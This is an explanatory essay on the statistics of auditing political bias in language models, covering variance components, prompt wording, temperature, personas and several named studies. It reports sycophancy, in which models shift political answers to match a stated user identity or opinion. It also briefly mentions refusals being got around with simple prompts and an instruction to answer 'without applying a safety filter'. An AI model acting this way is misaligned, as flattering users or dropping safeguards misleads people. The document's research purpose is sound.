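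An auditor can use the scores to estimate $\rho$, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between topics. Suppose that with five prompts per topic, the scores within a topic have a variance of 10 and the topic averages have a variance of 15. About 10/5 = 2 of that 15 comes from the particular prompts, which leaves 13 for real differences between topics. The estimate of $\rho$ is then 13/(13 + 10), or 0.57.

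The number of topics also limits the best-known partisan result from IssueBench. Röttger and colleagues collected five answers to each of 1,000 templates for every issue, but could match only 20 of the 212 issues to data on American voters. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20. If these were a random sample of issues, the 95% interval for the share on which the models are closer to Democrats would be 64% to 95%. Röttger and colleagues say it is unclear whether the 20 issues are representative, and more templates would not resolve this.

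### How much each topic should count

An average over topics always involves weights, even if the auditor never chose them. A hypothetical model might score -6 on healthcare, -4 on immigration and +7 on policing. With equal weights, its slant is -1. If topics are weighted by their share of users' questions, its slant is -2.8 when half the questions are about healthcare, 30% about immigration and 20% about policing. It is +2.2 when 60% are about policing and the rest are split evenly between the other two topics.

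Bruinsma and colleagues gave every issue the same weight, so subjects that the voting websites asked about more often counted for more. Climate, environment and energy had 15 issues, while education had eight. Grok's nearest party was the Social Democrats, but the Moderates, the main centre-right party, were only about 0.002 further away, when typical distances were about 1.5. Slightly more weight on migration and crime, the subjects on which Grok was furthest to the right of the other models, would probably have made the Moderates its nearest party.

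Uneven weights also reduce precision. If the topics are equally noisy and the weights $w_k$ add up to one, the average is worth only

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

equally weighted topics. With ten topics, one of which gets half the weight, that comes to 3.6. An auditor who weights by actual use therefore needs more topics to reach the same precision. Publishing the score for each topic lets readers apply their own weights, and fixing the headline weights in advance prevents the auditor from picking the ones that give the most striking result.

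### The Washington Post test

The choice of prompts was central to a dispute in the summer of 2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a Washington Post test of six models that used questions from the study Stanford GSB described. The questions covered subjects such as the electoral college, the death penalty, single-payer healthcare and whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. The Post told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and to write at a ninth-grade level. A reporter then labelled each answer by hand as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post asked each question five times and found the results fairly stable.

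In The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the social network Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 30 questions, Claude and Grok differ by a single answer.

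OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room to give context.

A critic of the Post's method then re-ran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and published the code and data. The critic first removed the word limit, then all of the Post's instructions, and finally the questions that set a mainstream position against a fringe one. The table shows the share of left-only answers at each stage, with 95% intervals in brackets.

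| Prompts | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the Post reported | 80% (63-90) | 43.3% (27-61) |
| Without the word limit | 62% (44-77) | 16.7% (7-34) |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% (20-52) | 9.3% (3-25) |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% (6-38) | 0% (0-17) |

The re-run's percentages are consistent with five answers per question, which would give each model 150 answers to 30 questions, or 95 answers to 19 questions in the last row. The intervals count each question only once, as if repeating it added no information. This is cautious, but only slightly so if a model usually gives the same kind of answer each time.

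### What changed in the re-run

Some of these changes could be noise. When the critic repeated the Post's test on Claude with the original instructions, the left-only share was 38%, about 5 points below the published figure. Removing the word limit lowered GPT's share by 18 points. Treating the two GPT figures as separate samples of 30 questions gives an interval of -5 to 41 points for that drop, but both used the same questions, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller. Claude's drop from 16.7% to 9.3% could also be due to chance.

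Chance cannot plausibly explain the combined effect of the instructions. Removing all of them lowered GPT's share by 46 points, with an interval of 24 to 68 by the same cautious method. Claude's share fell 29 points from the re-run's starting figure, with an interval of 8 to 49.

These falls happened mainly because the 30-word limit changed what the test measured. An answer that short has little room for two arguments, so the Post measured which argument a model gives when it can fit only one or two. That is legitimate to measure and may matter for products that show very short answers, but it is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT gives one side when a user sets no limit.

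The fall in the last row is due only to the critic removing questions, since no new answers were collected. Without the Post's instructions, GPT gave 51 left-only answers, 36 of them to the 11 questions the critic dropped. GPT was one-sided 65% of the time on the dropped questions and 16% of the time on the rest. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to dropped questions.

A model with a low left-only share can still lean to one side, because an answer can present both sides and favour one. The critic had two newer models rescore the 95 remaining answers for such a preference. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT's answers, with an interval of 50% to 88% if each question counts once. They rated 67.4% of GPT's answers left of centre overall, but only 10.5% solidly left. The same models found some preference for the left in 29.5% of Claude's answers, but rated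 81.1% even-handed overall and 15.8% centre-left. The re-run undermines the Post's figures for one-sidedness, but it still showed a moderate left lean in GPT-5.5 and a weaker one in Claude.

### Can an auditor drop questions afterwards?

The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule was meant to exclude questions such as whether to conquer territory for its resources, because most Republicans do not want to do that, so a model that argues only against conquest is not showing a left-wing bias.

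This rule treats the parties alike and depends on voters' opinions, not on the models' answers. But the critic applied it after the Post had published its results, and a threshold of 20% or 40% would have been just as easy to defend. Someone who chooses a threshold after seeing the results can favor the one that gives the answer they prefer, even without meaning to.

Dropping questions because of the model's answers is much worse. Suppose an auditor tests the hypothetical model B, which has no slant and a standard deviation of 5, on 30 questions, then discards the five with the most left-leaning answers as unfair. The other 25 will average about +1.5, with an apparent standard error of about 0.8, so the model will seem to lean right.

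If the critic had removed 11 of the 30 questions at random, GPT's left-only share would have been between about 21% and 47% in 95% of cases. It was actually 15.8%, so the filter did remove questions on which GPT was unusually one-sided. A good filter would do this, because a model has less reason to give both sides of a fringe question, but so would a filter tuned to the results. To tell them apart, researchers would need to fix the rule and apply it to new questions that no model has answered. Until then, reports should give the figures for all 30 questions and for the 19 together, along with the results for other thresholds.

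### A forced choice in the midterms

A study published two weeks before the US midterms of November 2026 sampled a much narrower population of prompts. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises a report by TechCrunch.

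Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts. Each model gave 1,437 responses, three per race. GPT named a major-party candidate 1,111 times, choosing the Democrat in 1,082 of them, and refused 313 times. Grok named one 1,038 times, choosing the Republican in 952, and refused 375 times. Even if every refusal were counted as a choice of the other party, GPT would have favoured Democrats 76% of the time and Grok Republicans 67% of the time, and neither chance nor refusals can explain leans of that size.

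But the leans apply only to this kind of prompt, sent through the developers' interface with web search on. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo changed the search setting and the information in the prompt together, so the comparison does not show which mattered. In a smaller test of 30 races without search, GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok picked only three candidates, all Democrats, too few to show that its lean had reversed.

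People using the ordinary apps would rarely see such answers. Both companies' consumer chatbots refused to answer the question in Convovo's test, although Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's field audit, only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

Parikh argued that the leans could still matter in less direct conversations, such as when a user asks which issues are most important in a race. That is possible, but the 97% and 92% figures don't measure this, and an auditor would have to sample those conversations to find out. All the answers behind both figures also came from a single wording of the question, so an auditor can't tell from the number of races how much a different wording would have changed them.

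## How much wording and repetition move the score

An auditor with a fixed budget can use each call to the model to test a new topic, try a new paraphrase of a question, or rerun the same prompt. The best choice depends on how much the score varies across topics, paraphrases, and runs. These three amounts are the score's *variance components*, and an auditor who knows them can calculate the standard error of an audit before running it.

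### Topics, paraphrases and runs

The score of a single answer is the sum of four parts:

$$X_{tpr} = \mu + a_t + b_{tp} + e_{tpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average over the whole prompt population, $a_t$ is the extra lean on topic $t$, $b_{tp}$ is the further effect of paraphrase $p$, and $e_{tpr}$ is the random difference between runs. An audit with $T$ topics, $P$ paraphrases of each and $R$ runs of each paraphrase averages over $T$ values of $a$, $TP$ values of $b$ and $TPR$ values of $e$. If these are all independent, their variances add:

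$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{topic}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{paraphrase}}}{TP} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{TPR}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. The table shows five ways an auditor limited to 600 calls could divide them, assuming standard deviations of 10 points for topics, 6 for paraphrases and 4 for runs.

| Topics | Paraphrases of each | Runs of each | Standard error |
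|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 20 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 20 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With 30 topics, one wording and 20 runs, topics contribute 3.33 to the variance, wording 1.20 and runs 0.03. Of the 600 calls, 570 are repeats, which reduce only the smallest of the three. A model with a slant of -3 would be about 1.4 standard errors from zero in this audit, but almost three in an audit with 100 topics and six paraphrases each.

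Writing $N$ for the total number of calls makes the pattern clearer:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{PR\,\sigma^2_{\text{topic}} + R\,\sigma^2_{\text{paraphrase}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{N}$$

For a fixed $N$, raising $R$ or $P$ can only increase the variance, so ideally every call would use a new topic. In practice, topics run out. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, and Bruinsma and colleagues found 97 proposals on the Swedish voting websites. Once an auditor has used every suitable topic, the remaining calls should go to new paraphrases before repeats. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, similarly recommends at least three phrasings of each question, so that the auditor can estimate how much phrasing matters, and advises against repeatedly sampling every phrasing.

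Sometimes an auditor wants to describe only the topics in the audit. A claim about a model's score on the PCT, for example, concerns only those 62 statements. The topic term then drops out, and wording becomes the main source of error. In the example with 30 topics, the standard error would be 1.1 with one wording and 20 runs, but 0.3 with 20 wordings and one run.

### Estimating the components

An auditor can calculate the standard error after the audit without knowing the variance components, by averaging the answers on each topic and dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of topics. With 100 topics, six paraphrases and one run of each, the topic averages have a variance of 100 + 36/6 + 16/6, or about 109, which gives the same standard error of 1.0.

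Planning the next audit requires separate estimates of the variance from paraphrasing and the variance from repeated runs, so the auditor has to run at least some prompts more than once. Suppose three runs of the same prompt typically have a variance of 16, and the averages of three runs have a variance of 41.3 across paraphrases of the same question. Runs account for 16/3, or 5.3, of the 41.3, so the paraphrase component is 36. With only one run per prompt, the auditor would see a combined variance of 52 and could not separate the two components. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that language models score, used three runs for this reason.

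The topic component is harder to estimate because a small pilot contains few topics. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. In its trials on maths problems, most planning errors fell between -12% and +16% for pilots of 15 to 24 source questions, and smaller pilots were much less reliable. One pilot took 2,560 calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to plan, so it would be worthwhile only if the evaluators reused the estimates. An auditor who tests every new version of a model could reuse them, as long as the components stay roughly the same between versions.

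### When every topic shares a template

The formula assumes that each topic has its own paraphrases, but auditors often write one template and insert each topic into it. If the template pushes answers 3 points to the left, it does so on every topic, and adding topics does not reduce the error. The variance then has a fourth term,

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of shared templates and $\sigma_{\text{template}}$ measures how far templates typically shift all the topics together.

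Suppose this standard deviation is 3 points. An audit of 100 topics with one template and six runs now has a standard error of 3.2, up from 1.2, and adding topics cannot bring it below 3. Using the same six templates on every topic, with one run each, lowers it to 1.6. If the auditor instead writes six different templates for each topic, 600 in all, the fourth term almost disappears and the standard error is again about 1.0.

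This error is easy to miss because it does not show up in the differences between topics. With one template, the usual calculation from the topic averages would still give 1.2. The auditor can detect the error only by using at least two templates, averaging each one over all the topics, and comparing those averages.

Maths benchmarks have a similar problem when they generate many questions from one template by changing the names and numbers. In an example with 20 templates, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* calculates that going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation of a model's score by only about 2%.

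*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants and repeats as random samples from a larger set, but temperature and scoring method as fixed choices. Errors from a fixed choice shrink only if the researcher averages across several versions of the design. Otherwise, the paper recommends reporting how much the result changes under other choices. It counts a prompt as a variant only if the task, answer format and scoring stay the same. By that standard, removing the Washington Post's 30-word limit changed the design and was not a paraphrase.

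### Testing whether an answer survives rewording

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, applied this kind of reliability testing to political statements. Earlier studies had checked either a model's sensitivity to prompts or the stability of its output, but not both. The team took 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and added three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite that avoided the word "not" for each, bringing the total to 1,434. They also used six instruction templates and reversed the order of the answer labels in each.

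Six models answered every prompt 30 times. Ceron and colleagues counted an answer as stable only if the 95% interval for the share of positive answers excluded both 45% and 55%. This required about 22 of the 30 answers to agree. A statement passed the other tests if the model kept its position when the statement was paraphrased or the labels were reversed, and switched sides when the statement was negated or inverted.

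Larger models were generally more reliable. Llama 2 70B gave a stable answer to more than 80% of the statements, compared with about 40% for Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 took the same position across the six templates on 82.8% of the statements, while Llama 2 7B did so on only 35.9%. Llama 2 70B was about as consistent under paraphrase as six students who answered a sample of 50 statements.

Negation was much harder. On a scale where -1 means the respondent always switches sides when a statement is negated, the students scored -0.69 and no model came closer to -1 than -0.36. Models often agreed with both a statement and its negation, or rejected both. Paraphrases would not expose this, because a model that agrees with everything is perfectly consistent under paraphrase.

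Ceron and colleagues compared the models with political parties using only the statements that passed every test. They concluded that one could reliably claim a left lean only for models with at least 20 billion parameters. Selecting statements this way makes sense for deciding whether a model holds a stable position on an issue, but it can exaggerate the average slant. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 statements consistently to the left (-1), 20 consistently to the right (+1), and 40 inconsistently, and the inconsistent answers average zero. Its average slant is -0.20 over all 100 statements but -0.33 over the 60 reliable ones. An auditor who wants the average slant should keep the unstable statements, since users see those answers too.

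Later studies have mostly found that wording changes individual answers more than it changes a model's overall position. Chen and Elderson Nosti reworded their prompts about Dutch and Norwegian parliamentary motions and found that smaller models sometimes switched their vote, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. The models' overall positions and their agreement with each party stayed consistent under every wording. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) cites work showing that answer format, label order, personas, the user's identity and the model version can also change a measured position.

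To measure how much variation wording causes, researchers have to compare it with simple repetition. *BiAxisBias* (2026) did this in a bias test with two possible answers. Across five equivalent wordings, the answer changed at least once in 17.1% of 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Because more attempts give a model more chances to change its answer, the study also compared three wordings with three identical prompts on 320 of the combinations. The answer changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with the same one. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points, so wording had a real effect, but more than half of the changes seen with three wordings would probably have occurred without rewording.

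The overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 points across the five wordings, depending on the model. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same, with most changes in the middle. An audit that uses one wording may therefore be enough to identify the most and least biased models, even if it doesn't reliably measure how biased each one is.

### Three hundred versions of one questionnaire

Debevc and colleagues measured how much each feature of a prompt contributes to the score. They tested four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion. They gave each model the PCT in 14 languages, varying the introduction, instructions, answer labels and option order. They also ran the models at three levels of numerical precision, since storing a model's weights with fewer bits takes less memory but could change its answers. Some prompts assigned the model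 a political persona, in one of ten wordings.

Counting personas but not models or precision levels, there are 134,400 possible combinations. Debevc and colleagues used *Latin hypercube sampling* to choose 300 configurations for each combination of model, precision and persona. This method spreads the sample evenly over each factor's settings but pairs the settings of different factors at random. A few hundred configurations can therefore cover each language and instruction many times without covering every combination of them.

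Each language appeared about 21 times in a set of 300, and each instruction about 60 times. That is enough to estimate the average effect of a language or an instruction, but not to detect, for example, an instruction that has an unusual effect only in Slovenian.

Debevc and colleagues started from the two-part split described earlier, which statisticians call the law of total variance, and divided the variance between prompts by factor:

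$$\mathrm{Var}(C) \approx E_s[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)] + \sum_{k} \sigma_k^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{res}}$$

The sum covers the contributions of language, instruction wording and the other factors, and the last term is whatever they leave unexplained. The split is approximate because the sampled factors are not perfectly independent. Debevc and colleagues expressed each contribution as a standard deviation in compass points, on the scale from -10 to +10.

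Language was one of the largest factors, often shifting the score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Debevc and colleagues also report non-trivial shifts from instruction wording, answer labels and option order. Moving the question before or after the options consistently had a smaller effect than language, and numerical precision had the smallest effect in the larger models. Almost every factor was statistically significant in the seven largest models, but with 5,400 configurations per model even a tiny effect would be significant, so effect sizes are more informative.

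More English paraphrases would not reduce the differences between languages, so an English-only estimate of the model's overall score could easily be off by half a point or more. These differences also do not show that the models adopt each country's politics, because translation alone could shift the answers.

Changing the procedure sometimes moved the score more than changing the wording. In a separate English test, the models wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option. The table gives the resulting shifts in compass points. Negative numbers are shifts to the left on the economic axis and toward the libertarian end of the social axis.

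| Change | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an answer first, without reasoning mode | -0.65 | -0.72 |
| Writing an answer first, with reasoning mode | -1.91 | -1.54 |
| Turning on Qwen's reasoning mode in chat | -0.33 | -0.20 |
| Telling the model to accept each statement's premise | -0.01 to +0.81 | +0.59 to +3.12 |

The figures for writing an answer first come from only 12 matching configurations per model. Once differences between models are taken into account, both of these shifts could be zero without reasoning mode, and so could the social shift from Qwen's reasoning mode. The last row gives the range over 12 model variants. The instruction in that row told the model to accept the premise "without applying a safety filter", which made the models more willing to agree with statements such as one claiming racial superiority. It was one of five optional introductions, so an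 auditor who happened to use only this template could have moved a model's social score by up to 3 points.

Qwen's scores also varied less across prompts with reasoning mode on. On the social axis, their standard deviation was typically 56% of the value with reasoning off. But the average economic score also moved left, so the two modes differed in more than precision. They also used different sampling settings, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of the settings.

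### Why temperature zero hides the uncertainty

Many auditors set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token (*greedy decoding*), so that repeated runs give the same answer. Debevc and colleagues calculated the variance for their four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2. Lowering the temperature reduced the variation between runs of the same prompt but increased the variation between differently worded prompts, and the total stayed roughly flat.

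Suppose that a model, sampled at a temperature of 1, supports a policy 60% of the time under half of the possible wordings and 40% under the other half. If support is scored as +1 and opposition as -1, the average score for each wording is either +0.2 or -0.2. The variance between wordings is therefore 0.04, the variance between runs of the same wording is 0.96, and the total variance is 1.

At temperature zero, wordings that otherwise produce support 60% of the time always produce support, and those that otherwise produce it 40% of the time always produce opposition. The variance between runs falls to zero, but the variance between wordings rises from 0.04 to 1.

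In the 600-call example, suppose that temperature zero moves all of the run variance of 16 into wording, raising the paraphrase component from 36 to 52. With 30 topics and one wording, the standard error rises slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3, even though all 20 repeats now agree. With 100 topics and six paraphrases, the standard error stays at 1.0. Temperature zero therefore barely reduces the precision of an audit with many wordings, but it makes an audit with one wording look far more reliable than it is.

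Temperature can also change the average score. If every wording produced 60% support at a temperature of 1, the average would be +0.2, but at temperature zero it would be +1. An auditor who wants to know what users see should use the product's temperature.

Temperature made little difference in the Gemma models but shifted much more of the variance in the Qwen models. Debevc and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 as a compromise, because differences between political personas were clearest at low temperatures. They calculated the expected score from the model's probabilities. Auditors of closed models usually can't do this and need repeated runs to estimate the score.

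### Two audits with opposite results

Two audits seem to reach opposite conclusions about how much prompts matter. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with three political questionnaires and attributed more than 90% of the variance in scores to which model was answering. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) attributed 88% of the variance on an economic axis and 93% on a social one to the prompt, and less than 3% to the model.

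Both figures are shares of the total variance, so they depend on how widely each audit varied everything else. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across models, 0.3 across minor rewordings, and 8 across political personas. If an auditor varies the model and the wording, the model's share is 4/(4 + 0.09), or 98%. If the auditor varies the persona instead of the wording, the model's share is 4/(4 + 64), or 6%, even though the differences between the models are the same.

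Sakhawat and colleagues varied the prompt very little. Their test of 26 models repeated the same prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7, so it compared the effect of the model with that of repetition, not wording. Model identity accounted for 88% to 96% of the variance. Their test of wording used only seven models and ten short phrases, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition". The system instructions, answer codes and output format stayed the same. In this test, model identity accounted for 90% to 98% of the variance on the five scales in the main results, and the choice of phrase accounted for less than 2%. On another scale, which measures attitudes to authority, model identity accounted for only 73%.

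Even for these phrases, the share of less than 2% understates the effect of wording, because it counts only shifts that all the models share. If one phrase moved Grok to the right and Gemini to the left by the same amount, its average effect would be zero, and both shifts would end up in the unexplained remainder. Each model answered each phrase only once, so these shifts can't be separated from ordinary variation between runs.

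Both tests included Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its scores suggest that adding a phrase may matter more than which phrase the auditor chooses. Its average economic score on the PCT was -5.3 with no phrase and -6.3 with one. That gap is about four standard errors, while its scores under the ten phrases had a standard deviation of only 0.2. The tests may have run at different times, so a change in the model could also explain the gap.

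Bućan and colleagues varied the prompt far more but kept the wording of the questions fixed. They gave seven models 12 political personas, each written as a system prompt (the instructions a developer supplies before the user's first message) of 70 to 250 words. The personas ranged from moderate to hardline versions of left, right, libertarian and authoritarian positions. Each model answered 70 questions ten times with each persona and ten times without one, which produced 63,700 responses.

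Personas can change PCT scores more than switching models does. Without personas, the average economic scores of the 26 models in Sakhawat and colleagues ranged from -6.5 to -0.4, a gap of about 6 points. Debevc and colleagues moved a single model, Gemma 3 12B, from -7.4 with a Marxist persona to +6.9 with a free-market one, a gap of more than 14 points. Such personas will account for most of the variance in any study that includes them.

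Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's share is large "partly by construction", and they explain the contrast with Sakhawat and colleagues the same way. They argue that the model's small share is not by construction, because a model that refused to follow the personas would have stood out. That is a fair argument that all seven models could be steered. But the model's share would still rise if the personas were milder, so a share of less than 3% does not show that models differ little in their default slant.

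The models also differed in how they responded to each persona. This interaction accounted for 8% of the variance on the economic axis and 5% on the social axis, several times the share due to the model alone. The personas' length alone probably does not explain their effect. In a check on DeepSeek, a neutral persona of 228 words moved the score by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, while the four most extreme political personas moved it by an average of 37.8.

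The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models by an average of 52 points, and its left-wing counterpart moved them by 38. This difference is not evidence that the models follow right-wing instructions more readily, because six of the seven started left of centre and had further to move to reach the right end of the scale. With the left-wing persona, the models ended up 7.9 points from the left end, compared with 11.5 points from the right end with the right-wing persona.

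Standard deviations in scale points are easier to compare across audits than shares of variance. If two audits use the same scale and the same set of wordings, the standard deviation due to wording should be similar even if only one of them also tests personas. That standard deviation still depends on the wordings chosen, so auditors should list them.

For the same reason, the results with personas do not mean that 88% of a measured slant is noise. An auditor measuring a chatbot's default answers would not include a Marxist persona among the paraphrases, because it changes the political content of the prompt. But a company that adds its own system prompt creates a new population of prompts, so an audit of the default model may be a poor guide to its product's slant.

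## When the model adapts to who is asking

A user can change a model's political answers by revealing a political identity, even when the question stays the same. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*. It causes a problem in audits because all the prompts usually seem to come from the same kind of person. Suppose a list of multiple-choice questions leads a model to answer as if a left-leaning academic were asking, and this moves its score 3 points to the left. Every observation contains that shift, so averaging doesn't remove it, and it looks like slant.

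Survey researchers have long studied the same problem, which they call interviewer effects. *Measuring Support for Women's Political Leadership* cites evidence from African countries that people express more discriminatory attitudes towards other ethnic groups when the interviewer shares their ethnicity. Interviewers account for 1% to 12% of the variance in answers to face-to-face surveys, and usually less than 2%, according to *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*.

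Even 2% can matter, because interviews by the same person are correlated, just as prompts on the same topic are, and the design effect applies to both. If 50 interviewers conduct 20 interviews each, a share of 2% reduces 1,000 interviews to the equivalent of about 725 independent ones. If one interviewer conducts all 1,000, they are equivalent to only about 48. The researcher also can't detect the problem from the data, because there is no second interviewer for comparison. An audit in which every prompt implies the same asker is like a survey with one interviewer.

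### Six models and a conservative Republican

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel measured how much models' answers depend on who is asking. In April 2026 they gave GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 three sets of questions: the PCT statements, 25 items from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 Pew survey questions for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. In the first round they gave the models no information about the asker, and all six leaned left on all three sets.

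The second round used the PCT, the quiz and the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties. Some prompts began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," but were otherwise unchanged. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses. For each survey question, Törnberg and Schimmel calculated how far the model's answer was from the answers of each party's supporters on the ordered list of options. The table shows how often the models were closer to Democrats.

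| Stated asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70-77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figure with no stated asker |
| Progressive Democrat | 85-93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14-43% |

The conservative identity lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. On the PCT, five of the six models moved from left to right of centre when the asker was a conservative Republican. The sixth, GPT-4o, also moved right but stayed left of centre.

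Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, using the 30 most partisan questions. When the prompt did not describe the asker, the models named the answer Democrats favour 75% of the time and the answer Republicans favour 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% of the time for a conservative one. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how models adapt their answers to an assumed asker who expects left-leaning ones. They accept that the lean is real under the usual audit prompts, and do not claim that it would disappear under a neutral prompt.

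### Does the assumed asker cause the default lean?

The experiment leaves little doubt that a stated identity can change these models' answers a great deal, but it is much less clear whether an assumed identity explains their lean when none is stated.

The main argument that models assume by default that a progressive is asking is that telling them so changes their answers much less than telling them the asker is conservative. Measured by distance from the parties' answers, the shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left. But a ceiling would also produce an asymmetry. A model that is closer to Democrats on about 74% of questions can move only 26 points left but 74 points right. Using the middle of each reported range, the progressive identity moved the models through roughly half of the available room, and the conservative identity through about 60%. Adjusting for the available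 room therefore removes most of the asymmetry in the share of questions on which the models are closer to Democrats.

The ratio of eight is also fragile because it divides by a number close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel collected four answers to each question, the progressive identity's average effect on the distance from Democrats was 0.000. The distance is unsigned, so it can miss real movement. If a model moves from slightly right of the typical Democrat to equally far left, its distance stays the same. Bernardelle and colleagues, whose study Bućan and colleagues cite, found a similar asymmetry when they gave the persona to the model instead of the asker: models responded more strongly to right-authoritarian personas than to left-libertarian ones.

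Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models with the strongest left lean also moved furthest right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a model with firm left-wing views should shift less, and they acknowledge that ceiling and floor effects would produce the same correlation. It would arise in any case from how the shift is calculated, because the shift is the difference between a model's position with the conservative asker and its baseline, so the baseline is part of both quantities being correlated. If the two positions were unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation between lean and shift would still be about 0.71.

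Six models are also too few to estimate it well, since the 95% interval runs from about -0.03 to 0.98. The small number of models limits the test of the asymmetry too. The test calculates how often a result this strong would appear if the direction of each model's asymmetry were random. Six models have 64 possible combinations of directions, and all six agree in only two. The p-value of 0.031 is therefore 2/64, the lowest that six models can produce, however large the effect.

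Another explanation is that the models have a real left lean by default and treat the stated identity partly as an instruction. A model can easily read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative Republican's view. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models predicted that the asker wanted a Democratic answer even when the prompt stated no identity. But a model that treats the left-leaning answer as correct might also predict that the asker wants to hear it, so the 75% figure does not show whether that prediction causes the left-leaning answers.

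Two of their smaller tests suggest that the models don't assume a strongly left-leaning asker. In one, the models described the default asker, nearly always as a researcher or pollster. That person's politics were rated 3.9 on average, close to the midpoint of 4, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). In the other, the asker was "an ordinary American", a student or a retiree. If the models leaned left because they assumed a progressive was asking, changing the asker to an ordinary American should remove much of the lean. But answers shifted right by only 0.035, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican on the same questions, and GPT-5 alone accounted for about two thirds of the smaller shift. However, the models may also treat ordinary Americans as fairly liberal.

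Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, provide more direct evidence of a real lean. They reconstructed 5,376 human debates as conversations with a model and ran nearly 150,000 more with simulated users. In some of these, left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position for different reasons. For instance, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-wing user because of the burden on workers and the right-wing user because of state overreach. The models accepted the left-wing users' arguments more readily, even when users from both sides took part in the same conversation. Simple agreement with the current speaker cannot fully explain that preference.

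Further training on different political texts could largely erase or reverse the preference. Elbouanani and colleagues tested four open models that Törnberg and Schimmel had not used, so the results may not transfer. On balance, though, the evidence favours a real default lean that a stated identity can override. Adapting to an assumed asker may add to that lean, but probably not by much in most of the six models.

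### Labels, opinions and vocabulary

Users seldom state their party before asking a question. They are more likely to give an opinion, and a model's reaction to a stated party poorly predicts its reaction to an opinion. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models a neutral news item on each of 450 policy questions. The prompts also included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Three AI judges scored each response from -10 (left) to +10 (right).

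Kimi K2.5's responses differed by 15.8 points between right-leaning and left-leaning identities. When the user gave only an opinion, its responses moved away from that opinion, with a gap of 5.2 points, so an auditor who tested only stated opinions would conclude that Kimi doesn't flatter its users. Llama 3.3 70B's responses differed by 4.6 points between identities and 10.3 between opinions. Across all 13 models, those that reacted most to identity tended to react least to opinion, with a rank correlation of -0.76.

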